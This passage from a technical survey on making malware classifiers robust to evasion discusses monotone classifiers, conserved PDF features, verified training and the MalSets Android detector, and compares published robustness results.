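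Two theorems connect these constraints to feature-space attacks. According to one, a realizable attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the limits that these constraints place on feature values. Defenders can therefore prove robustness by showing that no permitted feature vector evades the classifier, because then no working file can evade it either. This argument holds only if the permitted vectors include every vector an attacker can produce. Šrndić and Laskov's mimicry test did not meet this condition because it allowed only additions.

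Under the other theorem, an attacker can evade the classifier if an evasive vector exists and he can produce a working file for every permitted change to the features. Images come close to meeting the second condition, because an attacker can set each pixel independently. Semantic features are meant to break that condition, so that even if evasive vectors may exist, no working malware has them.

### Monotone features and classifiers

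Additions are easy to automate, and they rarely interfere with the code that does the harm. Gimenez and colleagues show how a classifier can withstand them even though the attacker can alter almost every feature. They write $P \preceq_M P'$ if the attacker can turn program $P$ into $P'$ with a set of available changes $M$. A classifier $f$ with threshold $\tau$ is robust if, for all such pairs,

$$f(\phi(P)) \ge \tau \;\Longrightarrow\; f(\phi(P')) \ge \tau.$$

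In words, no available change can turn a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one.

The guarantee requires monotone features, whose values the attacker's changes can never lower, and a monotone classifier, whose score never falls when a feature rises. If $P \preceq_M P'$, then $\phi(P) \le \phi(P')$ because the features are monotone, and hence $f(\phi(P)) \le f(\phi(P'))$ because the classifier is monotone. A score that starts above the threshold therefore stays above it, however many changes the attacker makes.

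Surface features can also support robust classification, contrary to Xu and colleagues' prediction, if the attacker is limited to additions. For example, the number of sections in a Windows program is a surface feature, and standard tools can add sections automatically. But if the attacker can only add sections, and extra sections can only raise the malware score, the changes do not help the attacker evade detection. This guarantee does not ensure accuracy, because it would also hold for a classifier that flags every file.

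Adding material to a file can lower some features, such as the share of the file made up by a certain byte, though not the count of that byte. If the byte makes up 30 of 100 bytes, adding 200 others cuts its share from 30% to 10%. A monotone classifier also cannot use any evidence that a file is benign, including evidence that no attacker has planted. PDFrate, for example, treats fonts as a sign that a file is benign, but a monotone classifier cannot, because its score would fall when an attacker added a font. Using a feature that records the absence of fonts doesn't help, since adding a font would lower that feature. Tests of monotone detectors have found a loss of accuracy.

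Substitutions show why the features must be monotone as well as the classifier. In an example from Gimenez and colleagues, the attacker replaces a CreateFile call with an equivalent CreateFileEx call. Suppose a classifier gives 2 points for each CreateFile call and 1 point for each CreateFileEx call, and flags programs that score at least 2. A program with one CreateFile call scores 2 and is flagged as malicious. After the substitution, it scores 1 and evades detection. The classifier is monotone, but the features are not, because the substitution lowers the count of CreateFile calls from 1 to 0.

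Adding the two counts solves the problem, since the total is 1 before and after the substitution. The combined feature counts the program's calls to create a file, whichever name it uses. This is a very small semantic feature, and it works because someone knew that the two calls were equivalent.

Gimenez and colleagues also propose a method, ERDALT, that learns such combinations from examples of attacks. It passes the feature vector through a linear function $L$ before a monotone classifier sees it. Each known attack step changes the vector by some amount $\delta_i$, and training requires $L(\delta_i) \ge 0$ for all of them. After a series of steps,

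$$L(\phi(P')) - L(\phi(P)) = \sum_i L(\delta_i) \ge 0,$$

so the classifier's inputs cannot have fallen. The proof assumes that the set of possible $\delta_i$ is finite and that training includes all of it. That is a demanding assumption, because the same addition can have different side effects in different files, as Pierazzi and colleagues observe. A defender with one example of each kind of change may not have every vector that the change can produce.

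### Is monotonicity also necessary?

Gimenez and colleagues argue that the converse also holds, in the sense that the features of every robust classifier can be processed further so that the rest of the classifier is monotone. The classifier need not be monotone in its original features. In the CreateFile example, a classifier could be robust to the substitution by relying on the total, even though the individual counts go up and down.

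The proof orders all feature vectors by the score that $f$ gives them. A function $g$ assigns larger values to vectors with higher scores and equal values to vectors with equal scores. A second function, $h$, maps each of these values back to a vector with the corresponding score. Applying $g$ and then $f \circ h$ therefore gives the same result as the original classifier, and $f \circ h$ is monotone because larger values of $g$ correspond to higher scores.

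This construction works for any classifier, robust or not, since one can always sort vectors by score. Robustness is needed to show that the attacker's changes never lower the output of $g$. The proof does not justify this step, because the definition of robustness only prevents the score from crossing the threshold, not from falling. With a threshold of 0.5, a classifier whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.8 after an addition may still be robust.

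The theorem can be repaired by replacing the score with the decision, 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. By definition, a robust classifier's decision cannot fall from 1 to 0 under a change available to the attacker, so it is monotone. The theorem is then correct but less informative, because the processed feature can simply be the classifier's own decision, and knowing that it exists doesn't help anyone find it. Only the decision has to be monotone, and a monotone score over recognisable features is one convenient way to achieve this.

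### Why a sum can fail where a maximum does not

Many classifiers violate monotonicity because they add up evidence for and against a file. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, explain how this lets added benign features cancel malicious ones. For example, if a classifier flags files that score at least 1, and a file has one malicious feature worth +3, an attacker can evade detection by adding three benign features worth −1 each, which lowers the score to 0.

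| Benign features added | Sum | Verdict | Maximum | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | malicious | 3 | malicious |
| 1 | 2 | malicious | 3 | malicious |
| 2 | 1 | malicious | 3 | malicious |
| 3 | 0 | benign | 3 | malicious |

With three additions, the sum falls below the threshold even though the malicious feature is still there. The maximum stays at 3 because adding numbers to a list cannot lower its largest entry.

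A linear classifier computes this kind of sum, and so does the first layer of an ordinary neural network. Šrndić and Laskov's linear classifier may have collapsed under mimicry because the added benign paths carried enough negative weight to outweigh the contribution of the malicious paths.

Summing is safe if no feature can contribute a negative amount. In the example, the benign features would then count as 0 and the total would stay at 3. But small positive contributions from ten harmless features, worth 0.1 each, would still add up to 1, which is enough to flag a large benign file, while their maximum is only 0.1.

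Real detectors usually need more than a single number per feature. MalSets, the Android malware detector that Herzog and colleagues built, describes each feature by a list of numbers and takes the maximum at each position in the list. Additions cannot lower any of these maximums, but a later step could still use them badly. Suppose that one position measures malice and another measures signs of innocence, and that the final score is the former minus 2.5 times the latter. A malicious file with the values 3 and 0 scores 3. Adding one benign feature can change the values to 3 and 1, which lowers the score to 0.5 and gets the file past the threshold. MalSets therefore uses a final step with no negative weights. If $S$ is the set of features in a file and $o$ the set that an attacker adds, the result is

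$$f(S \cup o) \ge f(S).$$

This holds for any number of additions, even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier.

### When features can be removed or disguised

The formula assumes that everything in $S$ is still present after the attack. If the attacker replaces the +3 feature in the table with an equivalent that the classifier scores as 0, the maximum falls to 0 and the file evades detection. The proof is still valid, but it does not cover this attack. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that removal and obfuscation are feasible and place both outside their threat model.

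For PDFs, this is a serious restriction, since EvadeML could remove typical signs of a script without stopping it from running. For Windows programs, Gimenez and colleagues note that removing certain imported functions requires the malware's source code, which the malware's author has but someone renting it may not.

An attacker can also hide features by adding content. If the attacker embeds a malicious PDF in a benign one, a feature extractor that doesn't open embedded files misses the malicious PDF's structural paths, even though its content is still present. Compressing or encrypting a program's code has a similar effect on static analysis. Whether a change counts as an addition therefore depends on which content the extractor reads. A defender who wants the guarantee to cover embedded files has to unpack them first, as Slayer NEO does.

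Defenders can include more kinds of change in $M$, but each one may leave fewer monotone features. In the limiting case, $M$ contains every change that preserves behaviour, so the attacker can turn either of two files with the same behaviour into the other. A robust classifier must then give both files the same verdict, which means its verdict depends only on behaviour. By Rice's theorem, a computable classifier of this kind flags either every file or none.

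The definition of robustness is stricter than security requires, because it covers every file that the classifier flags, including harmless ones. If the filter that accepts only files it can prove harmless wrongly rejects a harmless document, the sender may be able to rewrite the document in a simpler form that the filter accepts. The definition counts this as a successful evasion, although nothing malicious has got through. If the definition covered only malicious files, the filter would satisfy it for every possible disguise, provided that its proofs are correct about what the PDF reader will do.

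## Controlled comparisons using conserved features

No program can determine for every file which changes would break an attack, but researchers can test changes to a single file by running the modified versions in a sandbox. In *Hardening Classifiers against Evasion*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017; final version 2019) used this method to look for conserved features of malicious PDFs, then measured how much accounting for these features in training improves a classifier. The study is the most direct early test of Xu and colleagues' proposal, although it covers only part of it. The features are hard to change, but they don't come from a semantic analysis of the file. The classifiers still only check for structural paths or keywords.

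### Finding the features that an attack needs

In Hidost 2013, a feature changes from 1 to 0 when no object remains at its structural path. For each path in a malicious PDF, Tong and colleagues therefore deleted every object at that path and opened the altered file in a sandbox. If the sandbox still detected malicious behaviour, the attack did not need that path. If it detected none, they added the path to a provisional list.

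They then replaced each object on this list with an object from a benign PDF and ran the file again. A path stayed on the list only if the replacement also stopped the attack. This step drops paths where an object has to be present but its content doesn't matter. Hidost records only whether something exists at a path, so some of the dropped paths may still be conserved features that the procedure misses.

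Different files gave different lists, because one attack may start its script through /OpenAction and another through /Names. Tong and colleagues pooled the lists into one for training, dropping any path that too many of the files did not need. They also tracked which paths depend on each other, since deleting an object removes everything below it in the tree.

Only eight of the 6,087 paths remained:

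- /OpenAction, /OpenAction/S and /OpenAction/JS, which lead to an action that runs when the document opens;
- /Names, /Names/JavaScript, /Names/JavaScript/Names and /Names/JavaScript/JS, which lead to scripts that the document stores under a name;
- /Pages, which leads to the list of pages.

Tong and colleagues derived the lists for two other classifiers from this one. Hidost 2016, Šrndić and Laskov's successor to Hidost 2013, merges paths that mean the same thing, which leaves 961 features. Applying its merging rules to the eight paths gave seven, without /OpenAction. The other classifier was a version of PDFrate in which each of the 135 features is 1 or 0. For this classifier, they deleted the objects that the attack needed and noted which features dropped from 1 to 0. After pooling, four features remained, which record the presence of pages, a type of page box, and the markers /JavaScript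 and /JS.

Most of these features describe how a script starts, not what it does. In the minimal PDF that Xu and colleagues drew, a script displays "hello" when the document opens. If an attacker replaced that script with an exploit, all eight of Hidost's conserved features would keep their values. A conserved feature can even be useless for detection. /Pages is one example, because harmless PDFs need a list of pages too.

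Testing one object at a time can also miss redundant objects. If a PDF has two triggers for the same script, the attack survives the deletion of either one, so neither counts as conserved, although the attack needs at least one of them. The derivation for PDFrate shows that deleting a necessary object removes the marker, but not that removing the marker breaks the attack, and EvadeML had already lowered the /JavaScript count in thousands of working variants.

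The lists also depend on the kind of malware. Every seed uses one of two script-based exploits. An attack that works through an embedded font would need other objects, and malware in another file format would need an entirely new list.

### Retraining with conserved features held fixed

Tong and colleagues trained the classifiers on all the features and used the conserved ones to make a simulated attacker more realistic.

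The training method is adversarial retraining. In each round, the experimenters use an attack to search for evasive versions of some malicious training files, add any they find to the training data as malicious examples, and retrain the classifier. They stop when the attack produces nothing new or after a fixed number of rounds. The attack can be EvadeML, which produces working PDFs but needs a sandbox, or a feature-space attack, which needs only calculations on vectors.

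The feature-space attack starts from the vector $x_M$ of a malicious file and looks for a vector $x$ that solves

$$\min_x \; f(x) + \lambda \sum_i |x_i - x_{M,i}| \quad \text{subject to } x_i = x_{M,i} \text{ for all } i \in \mathcal{S}.$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's score, which is positive for malicious files. With binary features, the sum is the number of features that the attack has changed, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each change, which Tong and colleagues set to 0.005 in most runs. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of conserved features. If $\mathcal{S}$ is empty, the attack is an ordinary feature-space attack with no constraint. The search adjusts one randomly chosen feature at a time until no single change improves the result, then repeats from other starting points.

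Suppose a classifier has three features, which record whether a file has a script, metadata and fonts, and a typical malicious file has the vector (1, 0, 0). The ordinary attack can delete the script, which gives (0, 0, 0). Files with this vector are harmless, but retraining labels the vector malicious, so the classifier learns to flag plain documents without scripts. If the script feature has to stay at 1, the attack must change the other features instead, for example to give (1, 1, 1), and the classifier learns that metadata and fonts don't make a script safe. This is useful against EvadeML, whose variants must keep a working script. It can still cause false alarms, because a harmless form with a script may have the same vector. The classifier then needs other features to tell the two files apart.

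Tong and colleagues trained Hidost 2013 on 5,586 malicious and 4,476 benign PDFs. They used 40 of the 500 seeds to generate evasive examples and kept 100 others for testing. Retraining with EvadeML took ten rounds and about six days on two servers, after which EvadeML could no longer find evasive versions of the 40 files. Retraining with the feature-space attack with conserved features took 220 rounds and produced 4,461 vectors, but did not require opening any PDFs. EvadeML then attacked each retrained classifier on the 100 test files.

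### Robustness to EvadeML

The table gives each classifier's evasion robustness.

| Training | Hidost 2013 | Hidost 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 16% | 2% |
| Ordinary feature-space retraining | 60% | 70% |
| Feature-space retraining, conserved features fixed | 87% | 100% |
| Retraining on EvadeML | 96% | 98% |

Fixing fewer than ten features raised robustness by 27 percentage points for Hidost 2013 and by 30 for Hidost 2016. Chance is unlikely to explain gains this large. With 100 test files, a measured 87% is compatible with a true value between about 79% and 92%, and a measured 60% with one between about 50% and 69%. These ranges assume independent files, but files that share two exploits are not fully independent. The difference between 98% and 100% is two files, which is too few to show which method is better.

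The original Hidost 2016 did worse than its predecessor, although Šrndić and Laskov had redesigned it partly to make evasion harder. Merging paths with the same meaning is a small step towards semantic features, much like adding up the counts of CreateFile and CreateFileEx. An attacker then gains nothing by swapping one merged path for another, but can still add benign content or remove other signs of malware.

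For Hidost 2013, holding the conserved features fixed worked less well than retraining on EvadeML. Tong and colleagues point out that they used one list of conserved features for all files, so the simulated attack could still remove something that a particular file needed. To compensate, they added 4,496 vectors, each combining the features of a benign file with those of a randomly chosen malicious one, and robustness rose to 94%. These vectors are labelled malicious despite their benign features, which encourages the classifier to behave like a monotone one. They don't guarantee this, because the classifier may treat other combinations differently.

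The constraint also improved accuracy on ordinary files. After ordinary feature-space retraining, Hidost 2016 still ranked malicious files above benign ones more than 99.9% of the time, but it detected noticeably fewer of them at false positive rates below 1%. A mail filter would probably have to operate below that rate, since 1% means about 45 false alarms on the 4,459 benign test files. With the conserved features fixed, Hidost 2016 regained some of the lost detections. This fits the three-feature example, in which the ordinary attack adds harmless vectors to the malicious training data.

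### Conserved features on their own

A simpler defence is to train a classifier on the conserved features alone. Tong and colleagues tried this, and EvadeML could not get any of the test files past the resulting classifiers. This was almost inevitable. EvadeML deletes, inserts and replaces objects, and these features had been classed as conserved because deleting or replacing the corresponding objects broke the attack in the sandbox.

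However, these classifiers were too inaccurate on ordinary files. The eight features for Hidost 2013 can distinguish very few kinds of document. A path can exist only if its parent does, so PDFs with a list of pages can have at most 30 combinations of the eight values. Any harmless document that starts a script in the same way as a malicious one gets the same vector, so the classifier has to give both the same verdict.

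Another attack exposed a problem with the features themselves. Tong and colleagues exploited a bug in PDFrate's search for names such as /JavaScript. They disguised the names so that PDFrate no longer recognised them but the PDF reader still did. This reduced the robustness of the yes-or-no PDFrate classifier that used only conserved features from 100% to 0%.

The attack still needed the script and its trigger, but it could work without PDFrate detecting them. Whether a feature is conserved therefore depends on the program that extracts it as well as on the malware. If that program parses a file differently from the PDF reader, an attacker can change the feature without changing the object. Fixing this bug would stop the attack, but the defender would have to find every such difference.

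The classifier that used all 135 features, and had held the four conserved ones fixed during retraining, kept 98% robustness against the same attack. The attack changed exactly the features that the training had assumed could not change, but the disguise probably left most of the other 131 alone, and these still resembled those of malware. A classifier of this kind can therefore stay robust even when a conserved feature fails.

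### Why statistical selection finds different features

Finding conserved features with a sandbox is slow. Tong and colleagues tested whether a standard learning method, $l_1$ regularisation, could pick them out from the training data instead. It trains a linear classifier with a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. A larger penalty leaves fewer features.

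In one run, they chose the penalty so that the number of selected features matched the number of conserved ones. In another, they relaxed it until the selection included every conserved feature.

| Classifier | Conserved features | Found in a selection of equal size | Features needed to include all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidost 2013 | 8 | 3 | 510 |
| Hidost 2016 | 7 | 3 | 154 |
| PDFrate, yes-or-no | 4 | 1 | 83 |

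Recovering three of the eight is far better than chance, since eight paths picked at random from 6,087 would rarely include even one of them. But to recover all eight, the method had to include 502 others, and for PDFrate it had to keep more than half of the features.

The method selects features that help separate the two classes in the training data, whether or not those features are hard to change. Nearly every PDF has /Pages, so this path does little to separate malicious files from benign ones, even if the attack depends on it. The method is also unlikely to keep both a path and its parent if one of them already provides most of the information, although deleting either object breaks the attack. Conversely, a surface feature such as the absence of metadata can separate the classes very well as long as attackers don't add metadata.

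Tong and colleagues had also tried to make the simulated attacker more realistic using path frequencies alone. They penalized changes to paths that were more common in malicious files ten times as heavily as other changes, on the theory that such paths were more likely to be part of the attack. Hidost 2013 retrained in this way had 10% robustness, compared with 16% for the original. However, the smallest penalty was also ten times as large as in the runs with $\lambda = 0.005$, so the simulated attacker may have made too few changes to produce useful training examples.

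### Attacks other than EvadeML

Retraining on EvadeML gave the best result for Hidost 2013 in the EvadeML test, but this advantage did not carry over to other attacks. One was MalGAN, which uses two neural networks. The first adds features to a malicious file's feature vector, and the second imitates the target classifier so that the first can learn which additions lower the score. The attacker needs to know the classifier's features and see its verdicts.

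Tong and colleagues ran MalGAN against both versions of Hidost and the yes-or-no version of PDFrate. The classifiers that had been nearly immune to EvadeML fell to 0% robustness in most cases, while those retrained with conserved features fixed stayed at 100% in all cases.

Tong and colleagues attribute the difference to retraining on EvadeML, which they say prepares a classifier for one specific attack. The experiment's design supports this explanation, because EvadeML takes all its benign objects from three PDFs, and the same three were used in retraining and in the test. Retraining also added at most 400 examples, from ten rounds with 40 files. The classifier could therefore pass the EvadeML test by learning to disregard the contents of three documents, which is little help against an attack that adds features common in benign PDFs generally. By contrast, the training vectors from the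 feature-space attack could contain any benign path.

The MalGAN result may overstate how well the feature-space method works. MalGAN changes vectors directly, as the feature-space attack does, so the test resembled the training. Attacks that produce real files are a better check, and the table shows Tong and colleagues' results for three of them. A dash marks the version of PDFrate with numerical features, for which Tong and colleagues identified no conserved features because an attacker can always change a number slightly.

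| Attack | Classifier | Retrained on EvadeML | Ordinary feature-space retraining | Conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry+ | PDFrate, numerical | 6% | 100% | – |
| Mimicry+ | PDFrate, yes-or-no | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse mimicry | PDFrate, numerical | 32% | 100% | – |
| Reverse mimicry | PDFrate, yes-or-no | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| Reverse mimicry | Structural paths | 28% | 47% | 97% |
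| Disguised names | PDFrate, numerical | 30% | 100% | – |

The clearest evidence for conserved features comes from reverse mimicry, an attack that hides a script in a benign document. The attack produces real files and was not used in retraining, yet the structural classifier's robustness to it rose from 47% to 97% when training held the conserved features fixed. The classifier probably learned that a path to a script is suspicious even when the rest of the document looks normal. The constraint could add little for PDFrate because ordinary feature-space retraining was already enough.

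Mimicry+ is an improved version of an attack that Šrndić and Laskov designed for PDFrate. The original attack adds content to a malicious file to make it resemble each of 30 benign files in turn, then keeps the version that does best against the classifier. In 2017, Tong and colleagues reported that their retrained PDFrate classifiers were robust to the original attack. Mimicry+ then got 94% of the test files past the numerical classifier retrained on EvadeML. The 2017 result was correct for the original attack but overestimated the classifier's robustness to a better one.

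The same could happen to the classifiers with conserved features. EvadeML partly adapts to them, since it uses the retrained classifier's scores to choose its variants, but its types of mutation and three benign PDFs stay the same. Reverse mimicry doesn't adapt at all. An attacker who knew how Tong and colleagues had trained Hidost would look for a way of starting the script that none of the eight paths covers, such as an XFA form. Even a move from /OpenAction to /Names is missing from the training examples, because the training holds both sets of paths fixed. The attack with disguised names comes closest to testing the assumption that conserved features stay fixed, but it targeted only PDFrate.

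### The robustness of yes-or-no PDFrate

The PDFrate results complicate the case for semantic features. Converting its feature values to 1 or 0 raised its robustness to EvadeML from 2% to 100%, without retraining or deeper analysis of the file. Tong and colleagues describe this as one of their greatest surprises.

This is probably partly because a yes-or-no feature limits how much an attacker can gain by changing it. After the conversion, the 70 fonts that EvadeML added to one file have the same effect as any other number above the cutoff, and adding more objects achieves nothing if the feature is already 1.

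The type of classifier may have made this limit more important. Tong and colleagues used a support vector machine that compares each file with training examples. The influence of an example on the score shrinks with its distance $d$ from the file, in proportion to

$$e^{-0.01\,d^2}.$$

With 135 yes-or-no features, $d^2$ can be at most 135, so even the most distant example keeps about a quarter of its maximum influence. Numerical features have no such bound. If a file differs from an example by 30 standard deviations in a single feature, the example's influence falls to about 0.01% of the maximum. An attacker who inflates a few counts can therefore move a file so far from the known malware that the malware examples hardly affect its score. This is only a possible explanation, because a constant in the classifier determines whether such a file is then classified as benign.

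Yes-or-no features are not sufficient by themselves, since both versions of Hidost use them and EvadeML evaded both easily. The converted PDFrate was also less robust than the first test suggested, because it stopped EvadeML completely but Mimicry+ got 16% of the files past it.

The converted PDFrate did much better after feature-space retraining with its four conserved features fixed, reaching 100% robustness to EvadeML, MalGAN, Mimicry+ and reverse mimicry, and 98% to disguised names. The constraint also reduced the loss of accuracy from ordinary feature-space retraining. However, the classifier still used the 135 keyword and metadata features that Xu and colleagues had considered too superficial.

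This is evidence against their prediction that such features could not support a robust classifier, at least for script-based attacks like those in the test. It isn't evidence against the idea that defenders should find out what an attack cannot change. Tong and colleagues used that knowledge to choose better training examples, and the classifier could still use features that an attacker can change, as long as it had learned that they are weak evidence.

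## Tests of classifiers with guaranteed limits on evasion

The retrained yes-or-no PDFrate classifier did well against every attack that Tong and colleagues tried, but a new attack might still defeat it. Other researchers have looked for guarantees that cover a whole class of changes, including attacks not yet invented. They keep simple features and restrict how changes to those features can affect the score. Such a guarantee is less useful if attackers can evade the classifier with changes outside the class.

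### Limited changes to a PDF's tree

Yizheng Chen, Shiqi Wang and colleagues trained PDF classifiers of this kind in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*. The classifiers are small neural networks that use 3,514 structural paths, extracted with Hidost's software and each recorded as present or absent. PDFrate's features were unsuitable because they include counts, which an attacker can raise almost without limit by adding pages.

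An earlier attempt to retrain a PDF classifier on evasive files raised its false positive rate to as much as 85%. Chen and colleagues therefore wanted to permit only small changes. To measure size in a way that suits PDFs, they count the branches directly below the root that differ between two files. Their data contain 42 such branches. Pasting a thousand benign pages under /Root/Pages changes one branch, although it can alter up to 1,195 features. Adding metadata also changes one branch but alters at most four features.

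They then defined several robustness properties, each of which requires the classifier to keep flagging a malicious PDF after any change of a certain kind:

- deletions within any one branch;
- deletions within any two branches;
- insertions within any one branch;
- insertions within any 41 branches, or in all 42.

The attacker can choose the branch and any combination of objects in it. For /Root/Pages alone, this allows up to $2^{1195}$ feature vectors, far too many to test one by one. Many of these vectors don't correspond to working malware, because deleting a whole branch may also delete the exploit. Chen and colleagues accept this as long as the classifier doesn't flag many more benign files.

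### How verified training bounds the score

During training, the network minimises a loss, a number that grows as its output moves away from the correct label. For a malicious file with feature vector $x$ and label $y$, verified training minimises

$$L(y, f(x)) + \max_{\tilde{x} \in D(x)} L(y, f(\tilde{x})),$$

where $f$ is the network, $L$ the loss and $D(x)$ the set of all vectors that the permitted changes can produce. The first term is the loss on the original file, and the second is the loss on the worst altered version. Ordinary adversarial retraining estimates the second term by running an attack, which may miss the worst case. Verified training calculates a limit that the loss cannot exceed.

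It does this with intervals. Suppose that an attacker can set two features, $a$ and $b$, to 0 or 1, and that the malware score is

$$2 - \max(0,\, a - b) - \max(0,\, b - a).$$

Each maximum lies between 0 and 1, so the score cannot fall below 0. This bound is correct but too low, because the two maxima can't both be 1 and the score never falls below 1. With a threshold of 0.5, a bound of 0 would not prove the file safe. Chen and colleagues use symbolic interval analysis, which keeps track of how each intermediate value depends on the inputs. It gives the exact minimum of 1 in this example, but in a large network its bounds are still somewhat too low. The analysis may therefore fail to certify a safe file, but it never certifies a file that a permitted change could get past the classifier.

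The table shows verified robustness, the share of 3,416 malicious test files for which the analysis proves that no permitted change succeeds.

| Training | False positive rate | Deletions, one branch | Deletions, two branches | Insertions, one branch | Insertions, all branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.07% | 90.25% | 49.82% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial retraining, one branch | 0.15% | 98.51% | 87.47% | 0% | 0% |
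| Verified, one branch | 0.56% | 99.68% | 85.28% | 91.86% | 0% |
| Verified, one branch and all insertions | 1.89% | 99.03% | 58.58% | 99.00% | 88.99% |

(The conclusion of the paper gives 99.68% and 85.28% as the results for insertions and deletions. Both figures are for deletions, and the figure for insertions is 91.86%.)

Training on changes to one branch raised verified robustness to insertions from 0% to 91.86%, but it also raised false alarms from about 2 to about 15 among 2,698 benign test files. Protecting against unlimited insertions raised false alarms to about 51, probably because malware with enough benign content has almost the same paths as a harmless document.

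An attacker may still fail on some files when a classifier's verified robustness is 0%. When Chen and colleagues attacked the adversarially retrained network with insertions in one branch, 84.6% of the files withstood the attack. When they allowed insertions in all branches, 94.7% did. The second test allowed every insertion that the first did and more, so a competent search should have succeeded at least as often. It succeeded less often because it always made the change that looked best at that step. The verified figures do not depend on how good a particular search is.

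### Attackers who exceed the limits

Real attackers can alter as many branches as they like. To test how much the guarantees help against them, Chen and colleagues ran an improved version of EvadeML on 495 of its original 500 seed files. The new version chooses benign objects that change the features the network reads, and it keeps a more varied set of files between generations. It found working, evasive versions of all 495 files for both the ordinary network and the network with verified protection for one branch, so evasion robustness was 0% for both. The networks differed only in how much work the attack needed.

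Chen and colleagues measure the effort needed to evade a classifier by the number of insertions, deletions and replacements, and by the number of features that change. Two insertions, deletions or replacements were enough to get any of the files past the ordinary network, while getting past the verified network took up to 43. The ordinary network failed on every file once 133 features had changed, and the verified network once 475 had.

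Neither number directly measures how much work an attacker must do. Pasting in a single page can change many features, so changing 475 may take little work. The mutations are also automatic. Evading each network took between three days and two weeks on a desktop computer with 32 virtual machines, or 9 to 41 minutes per file. That time would matter to an attacker who needs thousands of different files, but hardly to one who wants to infect a single organisation.

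An adaptive version of the attack spread its changes over more branches, because the training had covered only one at a time. This reduced the median number of mutations from 11 to 8. The network that had also been trained against unlimited insertions was harder to evade, with an evasion robustness of 44% after three weeks of attack. Chen and colleagues say the search had got stuck and needed improvement, so a better attack might well reduce this figure.

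They also attacked the networks in feature space, and the results again show that such attacks can be misleading. Averaged over all their neural networks, only 0.62% of the malicious files withstood the attack when it changed the vectors directly. They then built PDFs from the altered vectors and opened them in a sandbox. When they counted an attack as successful only if the PDF still behaved maliciously, 94.25% of the files withstood it.

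The guarantees start from a malicious file that the classifier detects, whereas reverse mimicry starts from a benign document. The network with verified protection for one branch missed all 250 reverse mimicry files, and the one with added protection against unlimited insertions caught 50.8%. Tong and colleagues' structural classifier, retrained with its conserved features fixed, caught 97% in their own reverse mimicry test. The two tests used different files and training data, but the difference is large enough to suggest that knowing what an attack requires can be more useful than a guarantee about one branch.

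### Monotone detectors for Windows programs

Chen and colleagues limit the size of a change. With a monotone classifier, an attacker can add any number of features without lowering the score. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) built such a classifier for Windows programs in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*. Most of their work went into deciding which features an attacker could easily change, and in which direction.

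They began with about 200,000 yes-or-no features in 13 categories and dropped those that an attacker could easily switch both on and off. These included the internet addresses a program contacts, which an attacker can change by moving to another server. This left about 100,000 features from eight categories. Many of them record what a program did in a sandbox, such as which files it read or which entries it changed in the Windows registry, the system's central store of settings. An attacker can easily make a program read extra files, but removing a file access is riskier because the malware may need it, as when ransomware reads a file in order to encrypt it.

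Incer and colleagues had to redefine some features to make them monotone. A program can load the same library when it starts or while it runs, and switching between the two would turn one feature off and another on, so they merged the two features into one. They also merged the features for different packers, tools that compress or disguise a program's code, because an attacker can easily replace one packer with another.

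A monotone classifier generally cannot use evidence that a file is benign, but digital signatures are an exception. Anyone can remove a signature, but an attacker can't easily get one from a company such as Microsoft. Incer and colleagues therefore set a feature to 1 when a trusted company's signature is missing. A program with a genuine signature benefits from a lower score, and removing the signature can only raise it.

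They tested the classifier on programs that VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, collected between 2011 and 2014. At each of five dates, they trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. The monotone classifier detected 61.9% of the malware on average, with a false positive rate of 1.0%. An ordinary classifier with all the features detected 74.6%, with a false positive rate of 0.9%. Later papers cite this difference as a drop of about 13%. It is 13 percentage points, or about a sixth of the malware that the ordinary classifier caught, and it ranged from 8 points at one date to 20 at another.

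Incer and colleagues call this the cost of security. However, the monotone classifier also had half as many features, so the comparison does not show how much of the loss came from monotonicity. They also did not test whether malware still works without the features they kept. They judged from experience which changes would be hard, and concede that an attacker may find another way to get the same result.

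The feature that the classifier used most often was a reputation rating from the antivirus company Symantec, based on how often other people had run the program. An attacker would find this rating hard to fake, but it has little to do with the program's contents, so it is not a semantic feature of the file.

Incer and colleagues recovered most of the lost detection by flagging a program if either the monotone classifier or an ordinary one flagged it. One such pair detected 73% of the malware with a false positive rate of 1.1%. The monotone classifier alone detected 56%, and the guarantee covers only that part. An attacker could alter the other 17% to evade the ordinary classifier.

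Microsoft has run monotone models alongside ordinary ones in its Defender antivirus product since late 2018. It combines them differently, using stacked ensembles, in which a further model learns how to weigh the individual models' results. Microsoft confirms that its monotone models detect less malware overall than its ordinary ones, but says that one monotone model protects an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model catches. Microsoft also describes criminals who impersonated real businesses to obtain valid signing certificates. A signature is therefore safe evidence only if the list of trusted companies is short and carefully checked, as it was in Incer and colleagues' experiment. Microsoft's monotone models ignore certificates.

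### How MalSets classifies an Android app

Herzog and colleagues built MalSets, a malware detector for Android, to try to reduce this loss of accuracy. A standard program first extracts text strings from an app without running it. Each string names one feature, such as permission to send text messages or a call to a particular system function. Half of the apps have fewer than about 200 strings.

Earlier detectors usually kept a fixed list of about 10,000 strings and ignored all others. This is a problem because apps change quickly. In Herzog and colleagues' data, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had not appeared in the training year, and the fixed list covered only about a quarter of a typical app's strings.

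MalSets processes every string in four steps:

1. A text encoder from OpenAI converts the string into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers. Similar strings tend to get similar lists, so the detector can handle strings it has never seen.
2. A small neural network converts each embedding into 200 numbers. It processes each string separately, so adding a string does not affect the numbers for the others.
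3. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets takes the highest value among all the app's strings.
4. A final layer multiplies these 200 maxima by weights that cannot be negative and adds up the results to give the malware score.

The last two steps provide the guarantee against additions. The first two don't have to be monotone, which gives the detector more freedom than a classifier whose weights must all be non-negative.

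The text encoder in MalSets reads only the names of features, not the app's code, so its use doesn't show that MalSets relies on semantic features. The meaning of the names also seems to matter little. Herzog and colleagues tried simpler encodings with the version of the detector that lacks the monotone final layer, and one that just counts short runs of characters worked about as well as OpenAI's encoder.

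### Thirty months and five attacks

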